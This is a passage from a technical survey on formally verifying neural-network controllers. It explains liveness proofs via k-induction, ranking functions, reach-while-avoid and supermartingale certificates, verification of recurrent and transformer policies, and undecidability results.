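A run violates "something good eventually happens" if it is infinite and contains no good state. If the good thing must keep happening, an infinite run violates the property when it contains only finitely many good states.

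In a system with N states, any N + 1 consecutive states include a repetition. An endless run without good states must therefore return to some state, and the system can repeat the steps between the two visits forever. A path from an initial state into such a cycle is called a lasso. The run that whiRL found for the congestion controller Aurora has this shape, because the network lowers its rate until it reaches the minimum and then stays there. To prove liveness for a finite system, it is enough to show that every lasso contains a good state.

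For an infinite system it is not enough. A vehicle that halves its speed at every step never stops and never repeats a state.

Over-approximation causes the opposite problem, because it can create lassos that the real system does not have. Suppose a tool groups all moving states with speeds from 1 to 4. The vehicle can go from speed 3 to speed 2, so the group has a transition to itself, and the tool can't rule out that the vehicle moves forever. A spurious transition harms a safety proof only if it leads towards a bad state, whereas any spurious cycle outside the goal can make a liveness proof fail.

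Mandal and colleagues met this problem when they tried to prove that a spacecraft docks. They divided its positions and velocities into cells, used the verifier Marabou to find which cells it could move between, and looked for cycles. They could ignore a cell's transition to itself if one component of the velocity never changed sign there, since the spacecraft must eventually leave such a cell. But they gave up on this approach because longer cycles remained no matter how finely they divided the cells, and every cell had a path out of the region under study.

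### Ruling out k states without progress

For liveness, whiRL 2.0 uses a variant of k-induction. It searches for k consecutive states, none of them good:

Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ ¬Good(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Good(s_k).

The sequence may start in any state, so if the answer is UNSAT, every k consecutive states include a good one. Good states therefore keep occurring forever, and the proof needs no separate base case.

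For the braking vehicle, a state is good if v = 0. As in the safety proof, the query is SAT for every k without the auxiliary invariant v ≤ 4. With this invariant, the longest sequence of moving states has speeds 4, 3, 2 and 1. Five moving states in a row are impossible, so the proof succeeds at k = 5.

Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties of Aurora in this way. Both assume that the network conditions persist and that latency stays close to its minimum.

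- If all sending ratios equal 1, so that no packets are lost, Aurora eventually raises its rate. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If all sending ratios are at least 2, which indicates heavy loss, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

The earlier whiRL could not prove the requirement about heavy loss because it searched only for lassos of up to k states. Proving that no run can contain five consecutive states without a decrease rules out every violation, because an endless run without a decrease would contain five such states in a row.

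The result for excellent conditions is puzzling because the earlier tool found a counterexample in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate on a perfect connection. That counterexample contains two states in a row without an increase, so the two results cannot both hold for the same network, input ranges and requirement. Amir and colleagues say the earlier tool could not verify the property, which would fit the weaker requirement that Aurora eventually *changes* its rate. But their formal statement requires a positive output.

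An UNSAT answer proves more than liveness, because it shows that something good happens within every k steps. In a finite system, requiring this bound does not weaken the method. If k exceeds the number of states, any sequence of k states without progress contains a cycle, so some k works whenever no such cycle exists among the states the query allows. In an infinite system, however, every wait can be finite even though no single k bounds them all. For example, if the braking vehicle may start at any whole-number speed, every run reaches v = 0, but a run from speed V needs V steps, so the method fails for every k even though the property is true.

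### Ranking functions

A ranking function V removes the need for a common deadline. Let Inv be an inductive invariant. V has to satisfy two conditions:

1. V(s) ≥ L for every state s in Inv, where L is a fixed number.
2. V(s′) ≤ V(s) − ε for every transition from a state s in Inv that is not good, where ε is a fixed positive number.

A run that starts at s₀ can then take at most (V(s₀) − L)/ε steps before it reaches a good state, since otherwise V would fall below L. This limit depends on the starting state, so V can prove liveness even when no single limit holds for all starting states. Each condition involves at most one transition, so the check needs only one copy of the controller.

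For the braking vehicle, V = v works with L = 0 and ε = 1. The network lowers every speed v ≥ 1 by exactly 1, so a vehicle at any whole-number speed v stops after v steps.

The distance d is also a ranking function here, but only together with the safety invariant. While the vehicle moves, d falls by at least 1 at each step. The equation d′ = d − v sets no lower bound on d, but the invariant d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 implies d ≥ 0. Any controller that keeps d from becoming negative must therefore eventually stop this vehicle.

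An invariant can also exclude states where V does not fall. Suppose a different network brakes at speeds up to 4 but leaves a speed of 7 unchanged. Then v is a ranking function within the invariant v ≤ 4, but not over all states.

The minimum decrease ε matters when V takes real values. If the speed v halves at every step, it is never negative and always falls, but the vehicle never stops. Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove stability, allow this behaviour. As Abate explains, a Lyapunov function has its minimum at an equilibrium and decreases along runs around it. This can show that the state approaches the equilibrium, but not that it gets there in finitely many steps.

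With real-valued speeds, the braking network takes a vehicle from speed 0.01 directly to 0, a decrease of only 0.01. Other speeds can give even smaller decreases, so no single ε works for every moving state. Exempting steps that reach the goal repairs the proof, because every other step starts at a speed above 1 and lowers it by 1.

### The docking spacecraft

A ranking function can be hard to find for a more complicated controller. In the docking problem, a spacecraft must reach another spacecraft at the origin of a plane. Its state consists of its position (x, y) and velocity (ẋ, ẏ), and a network sets a thrust of up to 1 newton in each direction. The goal is a square 0.7 metres wide. For safety, the speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with the distance between the two spacecraft.

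*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of controllers of seven sizes. All but the smallest docked in at least 99 percent of runs. The share of runs that stayed within the speed limit varied from 5 to 100 percent, with no clear relation to network size. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so a query covering a typical run would contain dozens of copies of the network.

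The distance to the goal is the obvious ranking function, and the team used the Manhattan distance |x| + |y| because it suits linear solvers. But this distance does not always fall, since the spacecraft often approaches in a spiral. The counterexamples to k-induction typically lay in a cone-shaped region where the spacecraft is close to the origin along one axis and needs elaborate manoeuvres to dock. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts almost at rest near (0.53, 0.51), moves steadily away from the goal and turns around only after many steps.

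Mandal and colleagues therefore tried the weaker property that, after k steps, either the distance or the speed |ẋ| + |ẏ| has fallen by more than ε. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by that much repeatedly until it was negative, which is impossible. The property thus implies that the spacecraft moves closer to the goal at some point.

Even this required the smaller, retrained controller designed for verification. The team trained it from starting distances of 5 metres instead of 150, used the Manhattan distance in its reward, and removed its inputs for the current speed and the speed limit. The proof covered positions up to 25 metres from the origin along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. The team split this space into 71 regions, which required k = 5 on average. Regions near the goal were the hardest. Half of the regions took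 less than 2 seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes.

The result does not prove that the spacecraft docks. A run could alternate between distance 2 with speed 1 and distance 1 with speed 2. At every step, either the distance or the speed falls, yet the run never gets closer than 1. Mandal and colleagues note that a full proof would also have to show that once a spacecraft has begun to approach, it keeps getting closer by some minimum amount. They leave this to future work.

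### Reach-while-avoid certificates

The same group obtained a complete proof by learning a function instead of using the distance. A reach-while-avoid certificate proves that the system reaches a goal and avoids all unsafe states on the way. It is a function V with a lower bound and three numbers α > β and ε > 0, such that:

1. V(s) ≤ β for every initial state s.
2. V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s.
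3. V(s′) ≤ V(s) − ε for every transition from a state s that is outside the goal and has V(s) ≤ β.

V acts as both a barrier and a ranking function. A run starts with V ≤ β, and V can only fall until the run reaches the goal, so the run never enters an unsafe state. Since V has a lower bound, the run must reach the goal after finitely many steps.

For the braking vehicle, let V = v in every state from which the vehicle can stop in time, and V = 5 in all other states. All three conditions hold with α = 5, β = 4 and ε = 1, because the vehicle starts at V = 4, every collision has V = 5, and each step from a moving state with V ≤ 4 lowers V by 1.

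Mandal and colleagues represented V with a network that has two layers of 30 neurons and trained it together with a controller that has two layers of 20. They used Marabou to search for violations and kept training on points near each counterexample until none remained.

Two changes made this practical. The team fixed V at a low value in the goal and a high value in the unsafe states, so the network only had to learn V for the other states. They also no longer required the minimum decrease on steps that reach the goal. They call this version a filtered certificate.

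To cover larger starting regions, they trained several controllers in stages. Each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region certified in the previous stage. At runtime, a simple rule selects a controller for the starting state and switches to the preceding one when the spacecraft enters that controller's region.

The table gives the number of successful attempts out of five, each limited to 12 hours. The spacecraft starts at rest, anywhere in a square that extends the given distance from the origin along each axis. For the staged version, the count is for the last stage.

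| Starting region | Plain certificate | Filtered | Filtered, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 5 | not needed |
| 2 m | 0 | 5 | not needed |
| 3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 m | not run | not run | 5 |

Covering the 11-metre region took five stages and about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest successful attempt at each stage. The original benchmark has starting distances of up to 150 metres, so the proof covers a small part of it. The proof also applies only to controllers trained for the purpose and the rule that switches between them, not to an already deployed network.

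The proof also doesn't give a useful limit on the docking time. The team used β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷ and set V to −10 in the goal. If −10 is the lowest value V takes, a single stage guarantees arrival within 110 million steps. Simulated spacecraft with controllers of similar size needed only 50 to 60 steps. A larger ε would give a tighter limit but is harder to satisfy.

### One network as invariant and ranking function

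Many requirements are more complicated than reaching a goal. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) handles any requirement in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It uses a neural network as the proof and applies the method to digital hardware, which contains no neural network itself.

The method first translates the opposite of the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run as it unfolds. Some of its states are marked, and a run violates the requirement exactly if the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it. To prove the requirement, one therefore has to show that marked states occur only finitely often. The network assigns a whole number V to each combination of hardware state and automaton state, and training also chooses a threshold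 κ. The conditions are:

1. V ≤ κ in every initial state.
2. On every transition from a state with V ≤ κ, V does not rise.
3. If the automaton is in a marked state before the transition, V falls by at least 1.

The set of states where V ≤ κ is an inductive invariant, and V is a ranking function on it. The hardware has finitely many states, so V has a lowest value and can decrease only finitely many times.

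One of their examples is a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each clock cycle. Signal a is on while the counter is below 60, and signal b is on when it equals 60. The requirement is that a stays on until b comes on. While the automaton waits for b, the certificate's value falls by 1 each cycle from 61 to 1, and afterwards it is 0. The automaton also has a marked state for the case where a turns off before b comes on, and it could stay there forever. No run reaches this state, and the invariant excludes it.

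To find V, Giacobbe and colleagues use a solver instead of gradient descent. The hidden neurons in V's network output only a sign, and its weights are whole numbers, so a solver for mixed-integer linear programs can look for weights that satisfy the conditions exactly on all the samples. If no such weights exist, the tool adds a neuron and tries again. An SMT solver then checks the candidate on all states and returns any counterexamples as new samples.

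The team compared the method with three established hardware model checkers on 634 tasks from 11 designs, allowing five hours per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Kind of requirement | Tasks | Giacobbe and colleagues | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

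The learned certificates offer no advantage for pure safety, but they solve the most tasks when liveness is involved. A version restricted to linear functions solved 48 percent of all tasks, compared with 87 percent for the full method, so the hidden neurons are useful. Giacobbe and colleagues caution that the designs are textbook-level.

The three conditions would carry over to a neural-network-controlled system, but the tools would be harder to adapt. With real-valued states, V would need an explicit lower bound, which a finite system provides automatically. Each solver query would also have to include the controller and the physics of the plant, making it much harder than a query about a small circuit. A quantised controller in a finite-state environment would be the closest match to the present method.

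### Functions of two states

A ranking function assigns a number to each state, whereas a *closure certificate* assigns a number to each pair of states. These numbers describe a transition invariant, a relation that holds between every state and all the states that can follow it after one or more steps. For the braking vehicle, one such relation is "the later speed is lower than the earlier one, or zero". This relation rules out a cycle of moving states, because no speed is lower than itself.

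*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes functions of a single state as inherently conservative for properties beyond safety, and reports that researchers have trained neural networks as closure certificates for systems with unknown dynamics. A closure certificate takes two states, so it has twice as many inputs as a function of one state. Sometimes no single function of a chosen shape works, for example no polynomial of a given degree. For these cases, *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) combines several functions of that shape, for both ranking functions and closure certificates.

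### Random environments

Some systems make progress on average but not at every step. Ignoring the obstacle for now, suppose the braking vehicle is on an icy road. At each step, its wheels grip with probability ½ and otherwise slip, leaving the speed unchanged. The wheels may slip any number of times in a row, so no bound k on the number of moving states holds for every run. There is no ordinary ranking function either, because the wheels can slip forever, although the probability of this is zero.

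A ranking supermartingale only has to fall on average. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, define it as a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) − ε

for every state s outside the target, where E is the average over the random disturbance. If such a function exists, the system reaches the target with probability 1. The function also limits the average time this takes. Every step outside the target uses up at least ε on average, and V can never fall below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most V(s₀)/ε.

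On the icy road, the expected next speed is v − ½, so V = v works with ε = ½. From speed 4, the vehicle stops in at most 8 steps on average. This bound does not guarantee safety if there is an obstacle, since a single slip at (10, 4) leads to a collision.

Lechner and colleagues train V as a neural network for a given neural controller, using counterexamples from a verifier. The average is difficult to bound because sampling the disturbance gives only a statistical estimate, so they developed a way to compute guaranteed bounds on the expected output of a network. They proved stability for controllers in two tasks. If the system never leaves the target region once inside, their proof also shows that it eventually stays there for good.

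When a system cannot succeed with probability 1, a certificate can establish a lower probability of success. For systems with continuous random motion, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a reach-avoid certificate, which guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β that the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. Proving a 99 percent probability requires β = 100. Existing neural controllers often fail such a test, and failure gives little guidance on how to improve them. The method therefore trains the controller and the certificate together.

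### Fairness

The probability of a slip may be unknown, or the environment may not be random. If the environment can make the wheels slip forever, the claim that the vehicle stops is false. The usual remedy is a fairness assumption, which excludes runs in which the environment blocks progress forever. Here, it would state that the wheels grip infinitely often. The assumption doesn't limit how long the wheels may slip between grips, so trying to rule out k states without progress still fails.

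Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use a certificate that fits this kind of claim. It proves statements of the form "if A happens infinitely often, then B happens infinitely often". Within an invariant, a function W that is never negative has to satisfy the following:

- In states where A holds but B does not, W falls by at least ε on average.
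- In states where neither holds, W does not rise on average.
- In states where B holds, W may change by any amount.

For the icy road, let the state include whether the wheels grip in the coming step. A means the wheels grip, B means the vehicle stands still, and W is the speed. W falls by 1 whenever the wheels grip and stays the same when they slip. From speed 4, the vehicle therefore stops after at most four steps with grip, however many slips come between them. This argument needs no probabilities because W meets the requirements for any sequence of grips and slips.

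A proof that relies on a fairness assumption does not cover runs that violate it, so the assumption has to be justified separately. The Aurora proofs also assume that network conditions persist. If excellent and poor conditions alternate, the proofs do not guarantee that Aurora ever raises or lowers its rate.

Abate and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning can supply W. During training, many algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Suppose a vehicle on a dry road earns a reward of 1 at every step at which it stands still, and γ = 0.9. The value is then 10 at speed 0 and 10 · 0.9ᵛ at speed v. Subtracting the value from 10 gives W:

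| Speed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3.44 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

W falls at every step until the vehicle stops. The smallest fall is 0.73, at speed 4. The falls keep shrinking at higher speeds, so without a speed limit no single ε would work for all of them. This is why one of the paper's theorems requires a common bound on the expected time to reach the rewarded states.

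Abate and colleagues experimented on a small random grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly by solving a system of equations. In a larger system, a neural network would only approximate the value function, and a verifier would have to check that the approximation satisfies the conditions.

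## Controllers that carry memory between steps

The controllers described so far compute each action from the current state alone. Aurora also uses past observations, but only because its modellers included them in the state. A recurrent neural network keeps some values from each evaluation and uses them in the next. This memory helps when a single observation doesn't contain everything the controller needs, for example when a sensor measures position but not speed.

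At each step, the network takes an observation and its memory h, then computes an action and a new memory h′. The invariant therefore has to describe pairs (s, h), where s is the state of the plant. The hidden values in h usually have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't use knowledge of the plant to set limits on them.

### One recurrent unit by hand

Consider a single unit that starts at h = 0 and computes

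h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x),

where the input x can be any number from 0 to 1 at each step. Suppose we want to prove that h never exceeds 2.

Unrolling replaces the unit with T copies, one per input. The highest possible values of h after one, two, three and four steps are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so the claim holds for four inputs. A fifth input requires a fifth copy and a new proof. As in bounded model checking, the result holds only up to the chosen length, and longer lengths take more computation.

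The invariant 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 removes this tie. It holds at the start. If it holds before a step, then 0.5h + x lies between 0 and 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2, so it also holds after it. The check uses one copy of the unit and covers sequences of any length.

Growing a set of reachable values would not find this invariant, because the sets [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on never reach a fixed point. We can instead solve u = 0.5u + 1 for the upper limit u that one step leaves unchanged, which gives u = 2.

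Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a general formula for recurrences h′ = ah + b, where a and b may vary within intervals and a stays between 0 and some number below 1. Write a_c and b_c for the centres of these intervals, a_r and b_r for their radii, and a_max for the largest a. The interval with centre c and radius r is then invariant if

c = b_c/(1 − a_c) and r = (a_r|c| + b_r)/(1 − a_max).

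In the example, a is always 0.5 and b has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. This gives c = 1 and r = 1, which is again the interval from 0 to 2.

### Memory that has to agree with the plant

Bounds on the hidden values alone may not be enough in a closed loop. Suppose the braking vehicle has no speed sensor, and its network stores the speed in h instead. The memory h starts at 4 and is updated at each step to h′ = ReLU(h − 1), and the action is a = ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h). From (10, 4), the vehicle brakes as before and stops at the obstacle.

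The limits 0 ≤ h ≤ 4 are inductive, but they allow h = 0 while the vehicle moves at speed 3. In that case the network never brakes, and the vehicle collides. The missing fact is h = v. It holds at the start, and every step preserves it because both numbers fall by one until they reach 0. With h = v added, the earlier proof with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 works unchanged.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for trained policies. Bounding each hidden neuron with its own interval allows combinations of values that no real history of observations can produce, so a verifier may report violations that never occur.

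### Bounds that grow with time

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) replaces the unrolled network with a feed-forward "snapshot" of one arbitrary step. Each memory unit becomes an ordinary input m, and one more input, t, represents the time step. The snapshot therefore has one more neuron than the original network, while unrolling a network with n memory units over T steps adds (T − 1)n neurons.

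The snapshot would be useless if m could take any value, so each memory unit gets bounds of the form

α_low(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_high(t − 1).

The factor is t − 1 because the memory is 0 at the first step. The user also fixes a horizon T_max, and t ranges from 1 to T_max.

In their running example, a unit computes v = ReLU(m + x) with x between −3 and 3, and v becomes the next m. The claim is that v stays below 16 for five steps, and the proposed bound is m ≤ 3(t − 1). The verifier Marabou answers two queries:

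1. Is the bound inductive? If m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3, then v ≤ 3t, which is the bound for the next step.
2. Does the bound imply the claim? At t = 5 the memory is at most 12, so v is at most 15.

For a single memory unit, a binary search finds the slope α_high. The slope is too small if the first query fails, and too large if only the second fails. A layer with several memory units is harder because each neuron may depend on all of them, so changing one slope can invalidate the bound on another unit. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer linear program to find all the slopes of a layer together, making the bounds as tight as possible. The program must include every step up to T_max, but only for one layer at a time.

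*The bounds depend on the time step, and the proof covers only T_max steps.* In the running example, no proof for unlimited time can exist, because the unit adds up its inputs and can reach 18 at the sixth step. But the same limit applies to units whose memory decays. For h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), the best slope is 1, since h can be 1 after the first step. The snapshot then bounds the new value by 0.5(t − 1) + 1, which proves h ≤ 2 for three steps and fails at the fourth. A constant bound of 2 would prove h ≤ 2 for unlimited time, but the template can't express a nonzero constant.

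Linear bounds can also be true without being inductive. In an example with two recurrent layers, the second unit adds up the outputs of the first. Jacoby and colleagues sum the largest possible outputs to derive the bound 9(t − 1) on the second unit's memory over five steps. At t = 4, the bound allows a memory of 27, which the one-step check can combine with a new output of 12. The result, 39, exceeds the 36 allowed at t = 5, although the real memory at t = 4 never exceeds 18.

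### Speed and precision on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. On a small network with T_max = 180, their tool finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool RNSVerify had not returned a result after 24 hours.

They then ran 2,850 queries on six networks of about 220 neurons each, with 2 to 8 memory units per recurrent layer. Each query tested whether changing every input by at most 0.01 could make the runner-up speaker score higher than the network's original choice. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The tool proved robustness in 1,919 cases (67 percent), and the rest were inconclusive.

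The table shows how many of 25 voice samples it could prove robust at each length.

| Memory units per layer | T_max = 2 | T_max = 5 | T_max = 10 | T_max = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to the bounds, which widen at every step even though the neurons' real values usually grow little. The method is fast on long sequences, but its bounds are often too loose to prove anything about them. These networks also only classify recordings, so no plant reacts to their outputs.

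### Invariants for recurrent agents in a closed loop

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave the first sound algorithm for proving that a recurrent controller keeps its environment safe for all time. The algorithm computes all actions the network could take after any sequence of observations from safe states, then checks that each of these actions leads from every safe state to a safe state. This check ignores which action belongs to which state, so it can easily fail for a safe controller. The short paper contains no experiments.

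*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends this work to several agents and to requirements in linear temporal logic. Each agent may see only part of the environment, and the environment may have several possible next states. A bounded requirement concerns a fixed number of steps, such as "the lander is upright after five steps". An algorithm can always decide a bounded requirement if all the functions involved are piecewise linear. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide all unbounded requirements, so their methods may return "unknown".

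| Requirement | How to prove it | How to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| P always holds | an invariant inside P | a finite run that violates P |
| P eventually holds | a search showing that every run reaches P within k steps | a lasso outside P, or an invariant outside P |

When a controller has memory, a lasso must return to both the same environment state and the same hidden values. If the environment state stays constant while a hidden value starts at 0 and follows h′ = 0.5h + 1, the pair never repeats, so a lasso search finds nothing.

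The published lasso algorithm can report a lasso that doesn't exist. It compares the sets of states that runs can occupy at two different steps without reaching P, and reports a lasso if the sets overlap. But the shared state may belong to two different runs. For example, if the braking vehicle can start at (10, 4) or (6, 3), the state (6, 3) occurs at step 0 of one run and step 1 of the other. The algorithm would report a lasso, although the vehicle stops in both runs.

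### Searching from below and from above

The invariant algorithm runs two searches at once over pairs of environment state and memory. One is the fixed-point computation described earlier, which starts from the initial states. The other starts from *all* states and repeatedly applies one step. After t steps, the resulting set contains every state the system can be in at step t or later, wherever it began. If every state in this set satisfies the requirement, and so does every state reachable from the initial states in fewer than t steps, then the requirement always holds.

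For the unit h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), the search from below never stops. If h can't exceed 10, the search from above gives [0, 10], [0, 6], [0, 4] and [0, 3], which proves h ≤ 3 after three steps. The upper bound keeps approaching 2 but never reaches it, so neither search proves h ≤ 2, although checking that bound directly takes one line.

The searches need a way to compute with sets of states. Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation through time, which carries a box of states and hidden values from step to step. If this is inconclusive, they use a mixed-integer linear program that describes the steps exactly. Their example is a unit

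z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z),

with z starting at 0 and both inputs between 0 and 1. With intervals, the first inner term can be 1 while the second is 0, so the bound on z rises by 1 at each step. In fact the first term is never larger than the second, and z stays at 0 forever. The exact program detects this.

Bound propagation also makes the exact program smaller. Here it shows that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second inner ReLU always passes its input through unchanged and needs no integer variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

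### Results on Gymnasium and PettingZoo

The experiments use simulated tasks from two standard libraries, Gymnasium for single agents and PettingZoo for multiple agents. Each run has a limit of 10,000 seconds. Piecewise-linear functions approximate the nonlinear physics.

**Cart-pole.** The pole must always stay within a given angle and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. Hosseini and colleagues tested four angles from π/40 to π/10. For a controller with 16 recurrent units, they refuted the requirement in 2 to 3 seconds per angle. For one with two layers of 16, they report finding invariants for all four angles in 5 to 12 seconds. For one with 32 units, they found an invariant for π/40 in 41 seconds. At the three larger angles, two runs timed out and the third ended after 7,571 seconds without an invariant.

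These proofs are hard to reconcile with the description of the method. An invariant for π/40 also proves every looser limit. Three of the four invariants for the two-layer controller come from the first step of the search from above, when the set still contains all states. By that description, the states include cart positions up to 4.8 units from the centre, which violate the requirement. The implementation may have used a smaller state space.

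**Pendulum.** The pendulum must eventually swing close to upright. The experiments paired three controllers, with 10 or 20 units per layer, with four target heights. Nine of the twelve runs finished, in 32 to 8,626 seconds, and three timed out. The searches went up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of these cases. Because the pendulum starts from an uncertain position, the gap in the lasso test could affect any refutation here.

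**Lunar lander.** The bounded requirement is that the lander's tilt must be below π/30 after a given number of steps. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units. Times are in seconds.

| Steps | Unrolling (RNSVerify) | Exact program alone | With bound propagation and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 6 | timeout | 93 | 73 |
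| 10 | timeout | 1,392 | 396 |

The full method is far faster than unrolling, but at ten steps it is only about 3.5 times faster than the exact program alone.

In Simple Spread, a PettingZoo task, two or four agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, for bounds of up to nine steps. The checking time grew almost exponentially with the bound. The unbounded results therefore all come from the two single-agent tasks with small networks.

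### Recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers in 2026

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact sets of reachable states when recurrent networks represent both the controller and the plant. Their method avoids building an unrolled network, but each step adds a binary variable to the sets for every neuron whose activation case is undecided, so the analysis still covers only a finite number of steps. Their illustration shows step 5 for a network with 10 hidden neurons. Users can limit the number of these variables, but this makes the result looser.

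Xie and Alanwar's intervals cover unlimited time, but for sequence models such as Mamba, which read long texts, rather than for controllers. Mamba suits intervals because each hidden value is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 and doesn't mix with the others within a layer. Intervals can fail when hidden values do mix. For example, the update

h₁′ = 0.6(h₁ + h₂), h₂′ = 0.6(h₂ − h₁)

rotates the pair and shrinks its length by about 15 percent at each step. But if we know only that both values lie between −1 and 1, the new values can lie anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2, and the box grows by 20 percent per step. A disc around the origin is invariant, while no box of this kind is. Xie and Alanwar also construct a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, whose real states stay within a range proportional to that of the inputs. Its interval bounds settle at a width of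 at least 0.94 however small the input range is.

A transformer policy can have a simpler kind of memory. The policy in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) reads a fixed window of recent states. If the loop's state includes this window, as Aurora's does, the transformer has no hidden values left to bound, though the state has many more variables.

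Bin Mohaya and colleagues train the transformer to imitate the optimal controllers of many linear plants. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the plant's state stays in a fixed region for all time. The argument resembles the one for the recurrent unit. Suppose the optimal controller halves the state x at each step and the transformer's error changes the result by at most c, so that x′ = 0.5x + e with |e| ≤ c. Then |x| ≤ 2c is invariant, provided the error bound holds throughout that region. But their error bound is the sum of the network's largest possible output and the largest optimal action, so it doesn't shrink when the network imitates the optimal controller more closely, and the region may not exist for a given plant.

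Their main certificate is statistical and covers a finite horizon. It uses test runs to bound the probability that a new run's cost exceeds the optimal cost by more than a chosen margin. This probability is below 3.1 percent for each of the 28 plants tested, with 95 percent confidence per plant. For 20 of them, that margin is less than 10 percent of the optimal cost.

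## Why neural components make invariants hard to find and to trust

Every safe loop has an inductive invariant, because the set of its reachable states is one. But a proof needs an invariant whose description someone can find and a solver can check, and neural networks make both finding and checking harder. The search therefore often ends with "unknown", even for controllers that have never failed in simulation. Even a complete proof covers only a model of the system, which may differ from the real machine.

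### What no algorithm can decide

Deciding whether a single evaluation of a ReLU network can satisfy given conditions on its input and output is NP-complete, even when the conditions are linear. A yes answer has a short proof, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the proof lists, for each neuron, whether ReLU keeps its input or replaces it with zero. Fixing these choices turns the problem into a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete even with at most four neurons per layer.

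Over unlimited time, the problem becomes undecidable. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every loop with a feed-forward ReLU network, whether the loop eventually reaches a given set of states. The proof builds a loop that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The loop's state contains the machine's internal state, the symbol it is reading, and the tape on either side, stored as two real numbers. The loop reaches an accepting state exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts.

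*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a version that is easier to follow, based on a two-counter machine, which is a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. The last line stops the program, and every other line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 unless the counter is already 0, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. Whether such a program ever stops is also undecidable.

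The state of the loop is (p, c₀, c₁), where p is the current line and c₀ and c₁ are the counters. The network computes the next state, and the plant just stores it. One way to build the network starts with a test for line ℓ:

q = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1).

For whole numbers, q is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. The instruction on line ℓ then becomes one of the following:

- **Add 1 to c₀:** c₀′ = c₀ + q and p′ = p + q.
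- **Subtract 1 from c₀:** c₀′ = ReLU(c₀ − q) and p′ = p + q.
- **Jump to line m if c₀ = 0:** p′ = p + q + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(q − c₀).

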